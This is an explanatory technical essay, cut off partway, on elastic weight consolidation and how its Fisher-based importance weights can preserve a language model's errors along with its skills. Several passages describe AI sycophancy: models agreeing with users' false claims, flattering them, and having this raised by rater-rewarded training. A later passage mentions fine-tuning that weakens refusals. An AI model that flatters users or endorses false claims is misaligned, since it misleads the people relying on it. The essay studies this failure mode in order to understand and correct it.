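# Elastic weight consolidation and the preservation of a model's errors

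## How elastic weight consolidation works

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on a new task without wiping out what it learned from earlier ones. It adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network's internal settings move away from the values they had before training on the new task. The penalty is strongest for the settings that most affected the network's outputs at that point. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Many studies of continual learning, in which networks learn one thing after another, still use EWC as a baseline, according to van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025).

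EWC is one of a family of anchoring penalties, which are terms added to the training loss that grow as a model moves away from an earlier version of itself. Such a penalty would seem to preserve a network's mistakes along with its skills, though how far it does so depends on how networks learn and forget.

### Why networks forget

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. θ stands for the full list of parameters and θ_i for one of them. Given an input x, such as an image or a question, the network returns a probability p_θ(y|x) for each possible answer y.

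Training reduces the loss, which is a score for how badly the network is doing. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the answer recorded in the training data. If that probability is 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

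Suppose a network has learned task A and is then trained on task B. The slopes now come from B's examples alone, so training changes the parameters to reduce B's loss, even those that A depends on. The result is catastrophic forgetting, an abrupt loss of performance on A. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. After a single round of training on adding two, the network could no longer add one properly.

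Language models also forget earlier tasks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. They note that further training can also damage reasoning and safety behaviour in larger models.

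One way to prevent forgetting is to keep the old data and mix it with the new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical for long sequences of tasks because the number of stored examples has to grow with the number of tasks. Instead of examples, EWC stores two numbers for each parameter: its old value and a measure of how much that value mattered to the old task.

### The penalty

The loss that EWC minimises during the new training is

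L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where the sum runs over all the parameters. L_new(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new data. The list θ* is the anchor point, the parameter values that the network had when the old training ended. F_i is the importance weight of parameter i. It comes from a statistical quantity, the Fisher information, and for the moment it is enough to read it as a measure of how much the network's outputs on the old data depend on that parameter (researchers compute it in several ways, which do not all give the same numbers). The penalty strength λ is a single multiplier for the whole network. Whoever runs the training chooses it, and a larger value favours the old behaviour over the new task.

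Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, which is why the method is called "elastic". The penalty's slope for parameter i is λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i), so the pull back towards the anchor point grows in proportion to the distance, as it does for a spring of stiffness λF_i.

Suppose two parameters both start at 1, and the new task alone would move each to 3, with a loss of ½(θ_i − 3)² for each. With λ = 1, the first parameter ends at 1.2 if its importance weight is 9, and the second ends at about 2.8 if its importance weight is 0.1. Neither parameter is frozen, and a strong enough gradient from the new data will move even the first one further.

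Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a parameter setting suited to the new task, B, is likely to lie near the one found for the old task, A, because modern networks are so large that many different settings give the same performance. Aich's (2021) tutorial, *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, states the assumption behind this argument, which is that some settings that work for A must also work for B.

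### Where the formula comes from

The quadratic penalty can be justified using Bayesian statistics, which treats training as working out how probable each setting of the parameters is, given the data. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) gives the clearest version of the argument.

Bayes' rule turns a prior (the distribution over θ before some data arrive) into a posterior (the distribution afterwards). Write D_old for the old data and D_new for the new. Once the old data are in, the rule for adding the new data is

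log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) − log p(D_new | D_old)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on the new task. The last term does not contain θ, so it does not affect which θ is best. The middle term contains everything the old data contribute. It is the posterior after the old task, which now serves as the prior for the new one. If that term were exact, learning the tasks in sequence would give the same answer as learning them together, so there would be no catastrophic forgetting.

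Nobody can compute the exact version for a deep network. EWC therefore uses a classical shortcut, Laplace's approximation. The old training ended at θ*, a low point of −log p(θ | D_old), and at a low point the slope is zero in every direction. When one expands the function around θ* as a Taylor series, the linear term drops out, and what is left nearby is a constant plus a bowl:

−log p(θ | D_old) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

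H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the bowl in each direction. A distribution whose negative logarithm is a bowl of this shape is a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. So the step replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, with H as its precision (the inverse of its variance). In directions where the bowl is steep, the Gaussian is narrow and the old data constrain the parameters tightly.

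To get from H to the importance weights, Huszár first replaces H with the Fisher information matrix multiplied by the number of old examples, assuming that the network already predicts the old data almost perfectly. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, the entries F_i that each concern a single parameter. For a network with a million parameters, this reduces a trillion entries to a million, but it ignores how a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Finally, Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace the number of old examples with the adjustable λ. Reversing the signs then gives the EWC loss.

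On this reading, the penalty approximates the loss on the old task. Huszár describes it as a proxy that is correct locally, so that minimising the sum of the penalty and the new task's loss approximates training on both tasks at once. Far from θ*, the true loss may differ from the quadratic penalty. The derivation aims to approximate the loss on the old data as they stood, including any wrong answers they contained.

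For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe adding a separate penalty for each earlier task, with its own anchor point. Huszár shows that this counts the first task twice, because the parameters reached after the second task already reflect the penalty for the first. The corrected version sums the importance weights across tasks and has a single anchor point, which moves to the latest parameters after each task. Van de Ven uses this version.

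### The original experiments

The first test on deep networks used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each task used its own fixed random pattern to shuffle the pixels of every image, so the tasks were equally hard but had different solutions. A network trained on task A, then B, then C, without returning to earlier tasks.

With plain gradient descent, the error on task A climbed steeply as soon as training switched to task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried a penalty of equal strength on every parameter. This protected A much better, but it left little of the network free to change, so the network could not learn B properly. With EWC, the network learned B well and kept A. Over longer sequences of tasks, EWC's error rate grew only modestly, while performance got steadily worse with dropout, an older remedy that switches off random units during training.

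The importance weights showed that two tasks differing only in a small patch of shuffled pixels relied on much the same parameters throughout the network. Two very different tasks relied on different parameters in the early layers but shared parameters near the output, where both had to produce the same labels, the digits 0 to 9.

Later work supports the basic result. Van de Ven split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. Final accuracy, averaged over 30 runs, was 69.5% without EWC and between 83% and 85% with it, depending on how the importance weights were computed. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that importance-weighted penalties did significantly better than a penalty that weighted all parameters equally. In both cases the network was given the identity of the current task, and EWC does poorly without that information.

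Kirkpatrick and colleagues then moved to a harder problem, ten Atari video games in sequence. The agent was a deep Q-network, which learns from the game score how valuable each joystick move is. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play, with a cap at 1, so the best possible total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, though its total fell short of what ten separate networks would have reached. The agent also had help from a module that recognised which game was on the screen, a separate short-term memory for each game and a few game-specific parameters, and EWC protected a game only after the agent had played it enough.

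To find out why the agent fell short, the researchers tested the importance weights directly. They took an agent trained on a single game, added random noise to its parameters and measured its score. Noise concentrated on the parameters with low importance weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the weights are informative. They then confined the noise to directions in which, by the same estimate, changing the parameters would not affect the output at all. The score should have stayed the same, but it dropped as much as it had under the noise aimed at low-importance parameters. They concluded that "we are over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". A low importance weight is therefore weak evidence that a parameter is safe to change, and EWC can fail to preserve what it was meant to protect.

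EWC also reached a limit in a simple linear network that memorised random patterns. It preserved more patterns than plain gradient descent until their number exceeded the network's capacity, and after that it did worse. Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain that under EWC the weights can only become more constrained over time, so the method models retention but not forgetting. They saw no such breakdown on MNIST or Atari, probably because those networks had ample spare capacity.

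### Describing what a language model does

A digit classifier's performance on the old task is a single error rate, but a language model has many behaviours, and its developers may want to keep some and lose others. EWC is also harder to apply to a language model because it needs reliable importance estimates for billions of weights (*MSSR*, 2026).

An alternative is to leave the parameters free and penalise changes in the outputs. The standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tells how far one probability distribution lies from another:

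KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and after more training these probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. If P is the old distribution and Q is the new one, the KL divergence is about 0.23. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.31, so the order matters. The calculation does not use the correct answer to the question.

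Marek and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep a model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy from before the new training. They define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Evidence is mixed on how well the divergence tracks lost ability. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets, whereas *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a moderate correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets.

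Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user writes "I believe the answer is X", X is wrong, and the model agrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which models agreed with wrong beliefs stated this way 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families. Models are also sycophantic when they give personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

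*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes a model's honesty, which is whether it states what it believes, from its accuracy, which is whether its beliefs are true. It identifies a model's beliefs by checking which answers stay consistent. If a model always answers Canberra when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia, but agrees with a user who insists it is Sydney, it is being dishonest as well as sycophantic. A model that consistently answers Sydney, whoever is asking, is honest but mistaken.

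A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, even though it gets three answers in ten wrong. A model that claims 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time is miscalibrated because it is overconfident. The confidence a model states in words can also differ from the probabilities it computes internally, and one may be well calibrated when the other is not.

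None of this arose with digits and Atari games, where the labels were reliable and a higher score was better, so preserving old behaviour meant preserving good behaviour. With language models, preserving old behaviour can also mean preserving bad behaviour. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but that later stages make their calibration worse. One of those stages, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that human raters prefer and can also increase sycophancy.

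Correcting these habits while training such a model further is different from adding an eleventh Atari game, because no parameter setting can give both the old answer and the corrected answer to the same question. The overlap that Aich describes is therefore missing where the correction is needed. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) treats the design of these penalties as a choice of what to preserve. EWC's designers chose to preserve skills they assumed were good. What does EWC do when the earlier training taught the network something wrong?

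## What the importance weights measure

In the EWC penalty, λ is the same for every parameter, and θ* is the parameter values at the end of the old training. Any difference in how EWC treats correct and incorrect behaviour would therefore have to come from the importance weights F_i.

Researchers compute these weights in two main ways, neither of which favours correct behaviour. One does not use correct answers. The other uses the answers recorded in the training data, but it can protect an error much more strongly than a correct answer.

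### Two versions of the Fisher information

Both versions start from the gradient of the log-probability. For an input x and an answer y, this is the rate at which log p_θ(y|x) changes with the parameter θ_i, measured at the anchor point. If the rate is large, a small change in the parameter makes the answer much more or much less likely. Squaring the rate removes its sign, and averaging the squares over the old data gives one number per parameter. The two versions differ in which answers go into the average.

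The model Fisher takes its answers from the model's own predictions:

F_i (model) = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p_θ*(y|x) [∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i]²

The sum runs over every possible answer and counts each one in proportion to the probability that the model gives it. The observed-label Fisher uses only the answer that the data record for each input:

F_i (observed) = average over old pairs (x, y) of [∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i]²

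Machine learning papers usually call this the "empirical Fisher". *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that statisticians often use the same name for the model Fisher computed on a sample of inputs, which has added to the confusion.

Once training has fixed θ*, the model Fisher depends only on the old inputs and the model's predictions for them. Replacing every label in the old dataset after training would not change the model Fisher. Training used the labels to reach θ*, but the importance weights contain no information about which of the model's answers are right.

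Martens's *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) splits the model Fisher into two parts. The first is how far each parameter moves the network's raw output scores, or logits. The second is how much the predicted probabilities change when those scores change. For a classifier that turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, both parts depend only on the input and the parameters. Martens also shows that, for such a classifier, the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores does not depend on the label. A wrong label changes the slope of the loss at that point but not this curvature.

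The model Fisher is also the curvature of the KL divergence between the model's old predictions and its new ones. For a small change δ in the parameters, the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ. EWC with the model Fisher therefore approximates a KL penalty on the old inputs, but ignores interactions between parameters.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information for three properties. It matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it can be computed from first derivatives alone, and it is positive semi-definite, so no importance weight can be negative. A weight near zero leaves its parameter almost free to move, but no weight can push a parameter away from its old value.

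### A model that agrees with a user

Suppose a user makes a claim and a model can only agree or disagree. The model has a single parameter θ and its input is always 1, so it agrees with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Earlier training left θ at θ* ≈ 2.94, so p ≈ 0.95.

The gradient of the log-probability of agreeing is 1 − p, or 0.05. For disagreeing it is −p, or −0.95. The model Fisher squares these two numbers and weights them by the model's own probabilities:

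0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

Elastic weight consolidation uses the Fisher information as its importance weight. Suppose a model agrees with a user's claim with probability p, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of agreeing. The weight on that parameter is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p = 0.95. The weight is the same whether the claim is true and the model is correct, or the claim is false and the model is being sycophantic.

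The observed-label Fisher depends on the recorded labels. If the label is "agree", the weight is 0.05², or 0.0025, whether the claim is true and the label is right or the claim is false and a human rater wrongly rewarded the model for agreeing. If somebody checked the false claim and recorded "disagree", the weight is 0.95², or 0.9025.

With verified labels, then, EWC preserves a confident error 361 times as strongly as a confident correct answer. Perhaps unexpectedly, accurate labels in this case make EWC preserve mistakes more strongly.

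Wiest's derivation of the observed-label Fisher explains this result. It starts from the aim of preserving the loss on each old example during new training. If g is the gradient of that loss, a small change δ in the parameters changes the loss by about gᵀδ. Squaring this change and averaging over the old examples gives the EWC penalty, with the full observed-label Fisher in place of its diagonal. The penalty therefore discourages changes in each example's loss, even if that loss was high.

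In the example, lowering θ by 0.1 reduces the loss on the verified error by about 0.095 and raises the loss on a correct answer by about 0.005. The error's loss is roughly 19 times as sensitive to θ, so its importance weight, which uses the squared gradient, is about 361 times as large. Because the penalty also squares the change in θ, it is the same for an improvement as for an equal change in the wrong direction. The label affects how firmly EWC holds θ in place, but the penalty doesn't reflect which direction would be better.

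Averaged over many claims, the two versions can be equal. If the model assigns "agree" a probability of 0.95 on every claim, and the labels say "agree" for 95% of the claims, the observed-label Fisher averages 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475, the same as the model Fisher. The two differ when the model is miscalibrated relative to the labels. Suppose a fresh set of verified labels says "agree" for only 60% of the claims. The observed-label Fisher is then 0.3625, more than seven times the model Fisher, so EWC would hold the parameter more firmly because the model was overconfident.

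### Confidence, frequency and sensitivity

The claim that EWC holds sycophancy "as firmly as honesty" is exactly true only for the model Fisher. Even then, the model must be equally confident in both behaviours, show them equally often in the old data, and have parameters that affect them equally strongly.

The effect of confidence is easiest to see by varying the probability in the example.

| Probability of agreeing | Model Fisher | Observed-label Fisher, label "agree" | Observed-label Fisher, label "disagree" |
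|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.6400 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

Under the model Fisher, the weight is largest when the model is least certain of its answer. An honest answer given with probability 0.6 has a weight of 0.24, about five times that of a sycophantic answer given with probability 0.95. The sycophantic answer gets the larger weight if the model is less certain of it than of the honest one.

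However, a lower weight does not always make a confident answer easier to reverse, because θ also has to change more. Lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.5 requires θ to fall by 2.94, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 requires a fall of only 0.41. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.21 for the larger change and 0.02 for the smaller one. At a starting probability of 0.999, the weight is so small that the penalty drops back to about 0.02.

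Frequency matters because each weight is an average over the old inputs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 inputs are neutral questions and the other 50 contain a user's false claim. If one parameter affects only the answers to neutral questions and another affects only the answers to false claims, then with equal confidence and sensitivity, the first gets 19 times the weight of the second. The choice of inputs can therefore change the weights considerably, especially when the sample is small. In one set of language experiments, Wiest computed the weights from 64 examples per task. A habit that appeared in none of the 64 would have added nothing to any weight, though EWC might still have protected it by accident if it shared parameters with something that did appear.

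Sensitivity is how far a change in a parameter moves the output scores. If the input in the example were 2 and θ* were half as large, the model would still agree with probability 0.95. But each change in θ would move the score twice as far, so the weight would be four times as large, at 0.19.

In a large network these effects mix, because each weight is assigned to a parameter rather than a behaviour. When honest and sycophantic answers use the same parameter, both contribute to its single weight, so EWC cannot protect the parameter for one kind of answer while letting it change for the other. Wiest makes a similar point about EWC in general, that one stored average can hide sensitivity that occurs only on some inputs.

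### Which version people use

It is often unclear which version of the Fisher information a given implementation of EWC uses. According to van de Ven, the original paper did not specify how to compute it and came with no official code, and later papers rarely describe how they compute it. Van de Ven found several versions in use and compared five of them on Split CIFAR-10, the sequence of five two-class photograph tasks.

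| Method | Answers used for the importance weights | Final accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every class, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, on a random sample of the old data | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled | One class per example, drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | The recorded label | 83.3% | 817 s |
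| Batched | Recorded labels, with gradients added up over 128 examples before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | None | 69.5% | 627 s |

The exact method computes the model Fisher, and the sampled method estimates it. The empirical method computes the observed-label Fisher, and the batched method roughly approximates it. Van de Ven thinks the batched method is probably the most common in continual learning, because two popular software libraries use it. It seems to have arisen from convenience, since standard tools readily supply only the combined gradient of a batch.

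The batched method adds the gradients before squaring them, so they can cancel. If 19 of 20 claims from the example above have the label "agree" and one has the label "disagree", the gradients add up to 19 × 0.05 − 0.95 = 0, and the batched weight is zero. Squaring each gradient separately gives an average of 0.0475. Gradients in real batches will rarely cancel completely, but the example helps to explain why the methods need different penalty strengths. On an easier benchmark built from MNIST digits, the batched method needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did, although all five methods ended with about 99% accuracy.

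Van de Ven recommends the exact method, used on a subset of the data if computing time is short. Its advantage over the empirical method on Split CIFAR-10 is a modest 1.6 percentage points, and the gap between the sampled and empirical methods is too small to be conclusive. These benchmarks also have reliable labels, so they test how well each version preserves a skill but not what it does with an error.

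Kunstner and colleagues had already argued against the observed-label Fisher in another setting, where it is used to speed up training by adjusting the size and direction of each step. They show that this "empirical Fisher" is not, despite its name, an estimate of the model Fisher from data, because it uses the recorded labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. Drawing one answer from the model for each input, as van de Ven's sampled method does, would give a sound estimate, and Kunstner and colleagues note that this takes no more computation.

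Their second criticism is that the observed-label Fisher shrinks towards zero as a model fits its training data, because the gradient on each example does, while the curvature of the loss generally does not. Martens gives a case with one parameter, in which the loss is ½θ². The curvature and the model Fisher are both 1 everywhere, but the observed-label Fisher is θ², which is zero at the minimum, θ = 0. EWC computes its weights at the end of training, close to a minimum, so in this case it would not penalise changes to the parameter, even though they would raise the loss.

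Kunstner and colleagues agree with defenders of the observed-label Fisher that it can approach the model Fisher when the model fits the data well, but only if the model can represent the true distribution of answers and has enough data for its size. Good accuracy guarantees neither condition. In their demonstration with logistic regression, a simple classifier, the approximation worked for a model with 73% accuracy and failed for models with 85% or more.

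In continual learning, the experimental evidence against the observed-label version is weaker than the theory suggests. *Fishers for Free?* replaced the Fisher with the running average of squared gradients that common training algorithms already keep, and EWC did slightly better with this substitute in all three of the paper's continual learning setups. Wiest compared the sampled and observed-label versions on ImageNet-R, a set of images in 200 classes, and the sampled version's 0.6-point advantage was within the margin of error. The choice may not matter much for keeping a skill that the labels describe correctly, but it matters more when some of the model's answers contradict the labels.

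The two versions are still easy to confuse. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines "the Fisher Information Matrix" as an average over recorded inputs and labels, which is the observed-label version. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies EWC to language models and computes the weights from the loss on the training text, where each label is the next word or piece of a word. If the text is a conversation in which an assistant flatters a user, the flattering words are the labels. A model that has learned to produce them confidently is like the model whose rater rewarded agreement. The importance weight computed from those words is small, as it would be for truthful words the model produced confidently.

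### Whether EWC is too weak to preserve anything

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that small importance weights are a main reason EWC often performs poorly. They analyse the observed-label version at the last layer of a classifier, where the importance of a weight leading to class k is proportional to (p_k − y_k)². Here p_k is the predicted probability, and y_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. When the model predicts the recorded class with near certainty, this value is close to zero for every class, so EWC assigns almost no importance to the weights that produce the correct answer.

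They tested the consequences on a model that handles images and text, training it on four tasks in sequence. In one of them, NLVR2, the model judges whether a statement is true of a pair of photographs. It reached 72.85% accuracy on this task, but after two further tasks under standard EWC its accuracy was 52.13%, close to chance. By their measure, it had lost 90.66% of what it gained from learning the task. With their modified method, EWC-DR, accuracy fell from 72.77% to 66.51%, a loss of 27.48% by the same measure. The model learned the final task equally well with either method, so EWC-DR did not improve retention by limiting how well the model learned that task.

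If standard EWC cannot keep a model from forgetting a task it had mastered, it may also be too weak to preserve sycophancy or miscalibration.

The objection has some force, and one of Wiest's language experiments supports it. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three tasks from the TRACE benchmark in different orders, and chose the penalty strength on separate validation data. The average final score was 57.0% both with observed-label EWC and with no protection. With the sampled model Fisher it was 57.6%, a difference too small to count for much. In that experiment, EWC preserved little of the model's earlier behavior, good or bad.

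But this weakness does not reliably stop EWC from preserving errors. A large λ can offset a small importance weight, and people who use EWC tune λ until the model retains what they want. On ImageNet-R, Wiest's tuned version of observed-label EWC raised final accuracy from 28% to 64%. The importance weights also vanish only for confident answers that match the recorded label, which include honest answers and any sycophantic ones that raters rewarded. They stay large for answers that contradict the label. At equal confidence, frequency and sensitivity, a penalty too weak to preserve the rewarded sycophancy is also too weak to preserve the honesty, and raising λ to preserve the honesty strengthens the preservation of both.

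Fixing the weakness can also make the problem worse. EWC-DR reverses the sign of the output scores while computing the importance weights, so a confident correct prediction looks like a confident error and produces a large gradient. In the example of the agreeing model, this swaps the two observed-label weights, so an answer that matches its label gets 0.9025 and one that contradicts its label gets 0.0025.

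If the labels are verified, this is an improvement, since EWC-DR then holds correct answers much more firmly than errors. If raters rewarded the model for agreeing with false claims, the sycophantic answers match their labels and also get 0.9025. Liu and Chang tested the method on standard benchmarks, where an answer that matches its label is usually correct. This may not hold for a model trained on human approval, and EWC-DR would protect the answers raters approved even if they were false.

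### When the labels and the model disagree

A well-trained model contradicts its training labels on only a few examples, but those few can supply most of the importance. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) measured this in BERT, an early language model, while using the observed-label Fisher to decide which parameters to preserve during compression. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the model's predictions contradicted the labels on 18,357 of 392,702 examples (less than 5%), and these supplied about 75% of the total importance. On a sentence sentiment task, about 1% of the examples supplied 85%.

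In the same experiment, compressing BERT with importance weights from only the wrongly predicted examples gave 70.6% accuracy on MNLI, against 69.7% with weights from the correctly predicted ones. The similar results hint that errors and correct answers depend on many of the same parameters. If that holds more widely, it would be hard to separate a model's errors from its skills with EWC, even if the errors were labeled.

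Wiest tested the effect by randomly flipping some of the training labels. A small network learned to sort 512 random points into two classes separated by a straight line. With 5% of the labels flipped, the mislabeled examples supplied 78% of the total importance, averaged over 20 runs. They supplied 79% with 10% flipped and 74% with 20% flipped.

The flipped examples contribute most of the importance because their gradients are larger. For each example, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the output scores is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the label. The network had mostly learned the straight line, so its predictions were close to the clean labels and contradicted many of the flipped ones. At a 5% flip rate, this squared gradient was about 81 times as large on the flipped examples as on the clean ones. In every 100 examples, the five flipped ones therefore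 contribute about four times as much in total as the 95 clean ones, which is close to the share that Wiest measured.

When the network contradicted a flipped label, the network was usually right. In the example of the agreeing model, the label was verified and the model was mistaken. The observed-label Fisher gives a large weight in both cases because it measures disagreement between the model and the label, regardless of which is wrong.

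The large weight also may not last. Given enough capacity and training, networks can memorise wrong labels, and then the disagreement disappears. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, followed this process in image classifiers, some trained on artificially corrupted labels and some on real mistakes by human annotators. They measured how many directions the last-layer gradients were spread across. The spread grew while the networks were memorising the wrong labels and shrank once they had fitted them. In the case of the human mistakes, about 94 of the 100 examples that contributed most to the spread at its peak were mislabelled.

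Their measure captures how much the gradients vary after the average gradient is subtracted, so it is not a set of EWC weights, but it suggests that the timing of the calculation matters. If EWC computes its weights when a network has not yet learned some wrong labels, those examples may dominate. If it computes them after the network has learned those labels, the formula gives them the same small weights as correct labels learned equally well. The same would apply to sycophancy that a model has thoroughly learned from its raters.

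Wrong labels can also damage EWC's ability to preserve skills. Wiest trained networks on a sequence of tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and tested them on clean labels. Flipping a quarter of the training labels reduced observed-label EWC's final accuracy from 56% to 28% and EWC-DR's from 59% to 46%. Some of the damage may come from learning the tasks with bad labels, but a version of EWC that Wiest proposes fell only from 60% to 53% with the same noise.

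Improved EWC normalises the gradients by dividing each example's contribution by the squared gradient with respect to the output scores, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The importance weights then measure how much the parameters affect the output, without the extra factor for how badly the model's answer fits the label. In the experiment with 5% flipped labels, normalising cut the flipped examples' share of the importance from 78% to 5.4%, almost exactly their share of the data. At flip rates of 10% and 20%, their shares fell to 10% and 20%.

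Normalising achieves this without identifying the wrong labels. In the example of the agreeing model, the gradients with respect to θ and the score are equal, so the ratio of their squares is 1 whether the label is "agree" or "disagree". This removes both the 361-fold difference and the effect of confidence. Wiest's small constant changes the ratio only slightly, and only for answers that already fit their labels very closely.

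Improved EWC thus comes closer than the standard observed-label version to preserving honesty and sycophancy equally strongly. It also preserves skills somewhat better, with a gain of 2.0 percentage points on ImageNet-R but none on TRACE. Wiest warns that a badly chosen preservation target can "protect the wrong behavior" even when the optimisation works as intended.

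## Why the anchor point assumes the earlier training was right

EWC's importance weights determine how strongly it pulls each parameter toward its value at the anchor point, θ*. Whatever the weights are, the penalty is zero at θ* and can only grow as the parameters move away, so adding it to the loss treats θ* as the best setting for everything the network learned before. That is reasonable if the earlier training achieved what the developers wanted. If it left the model sycophantic or overconfident, some moves away from θ* would be improvements, but EWC would still penalize them.

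### The term that EWC leaves out

Let L be the loss the developers actually care about, such as the average loss on the old questions when someone has verified the answers. Write δ for a change in the parameters. Near the anchor point,

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of L at θ* and H is its Hessian. The first term is a constant and the quadratic term is the same for δ and −δ, so only gᵀδ distinguishes a change for the better from an equal change for the worse.

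EWC keeps only the quadratic term. Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, write out the full expansion and show that EWC and several related methods are special cases of it. They explain that people usually skip the gradient term because the gradient is small when training ends. *Continual Learning with Recursive Gradient Optimization* (2022) goes further and defines the anchor point as one where the old task's gradient is zero.

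There is some evidence that this works for the loss the network was trained on. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested how well each term predicts forgetting. At high learning rates, the quadratic term alone had the lowest average error, perhaps because estimates of the gradient are noisy. But a loss based on verified answers can have a large gradient where the training loss has none.

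The agreeing model from the previous section (θ* ≈ 2.94) agrees with probability 0.95. Suppose raters approved of agreement on 95% of the claims, but only 60% of the claims were true. The gradient is the predicted probability of agreeing minus the share of claims labeled "agree", which is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 under the raters' labels and 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 under the verified labels. The curvature is 0.0475 in both cases, so the term that EWC keeps is correct for either loss, and the two losses differ only in the terms that it drops.

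Lowering θ by 0.1 reduces the verified loss by 0.035 through the gradient term and raises it by about 0.0002 through the quadratic term. The loss falls overall, but EWC's penalty includes only the increase.

The gradient indicates the direction of the correction more reliably than its size. The quadratic approximation puts the best value at θ* − H⁻¹g, which is 7.4 below θ*. The value that fits the verified labels is about 0.41, only 2.5 below θ*, because the curvature rises as the model becomes less certain. Keeping the gradient term would be equivalent to moving the anchor point, but calculating g requires the verified labels.

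Yin and colleagues identify other reasons why EWC's approximation can fail: errors in the estimated Hessian, the distance the parameters move, and the higher derivatives of the loss. The errors from these sources all shrink as the parameters get closer to θ*, but the error from leaving out g does not, because the missing slope is just as large at θ* itself. Yin and colleagues keep the gradient term in their analysis, but their "actual" loss is the expected loss on new examples from the old source, and those examples would include any systematic mistakes in the labels.

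Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information also assumes that the model is correct. Yin and colleagues note that the two are equal if the model matches the true distribution of answers. In a deep network, the Hessian has an extra part that depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the correct labels. This part is zero in the one-parameter example, where the score is a straight line in θ, but if a deep network has systematic errors, the curvature may be wrong as well.

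### An assumption of optimal alignment

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) state the assumption openly in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They study why fine-tuning an aligned language model on harmless material, such as maths problems, can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. They divide alignment into skills and give each skill a distribution D of ideal responses. The model's utility for a skill is the average log-probability it assigns to those responses.

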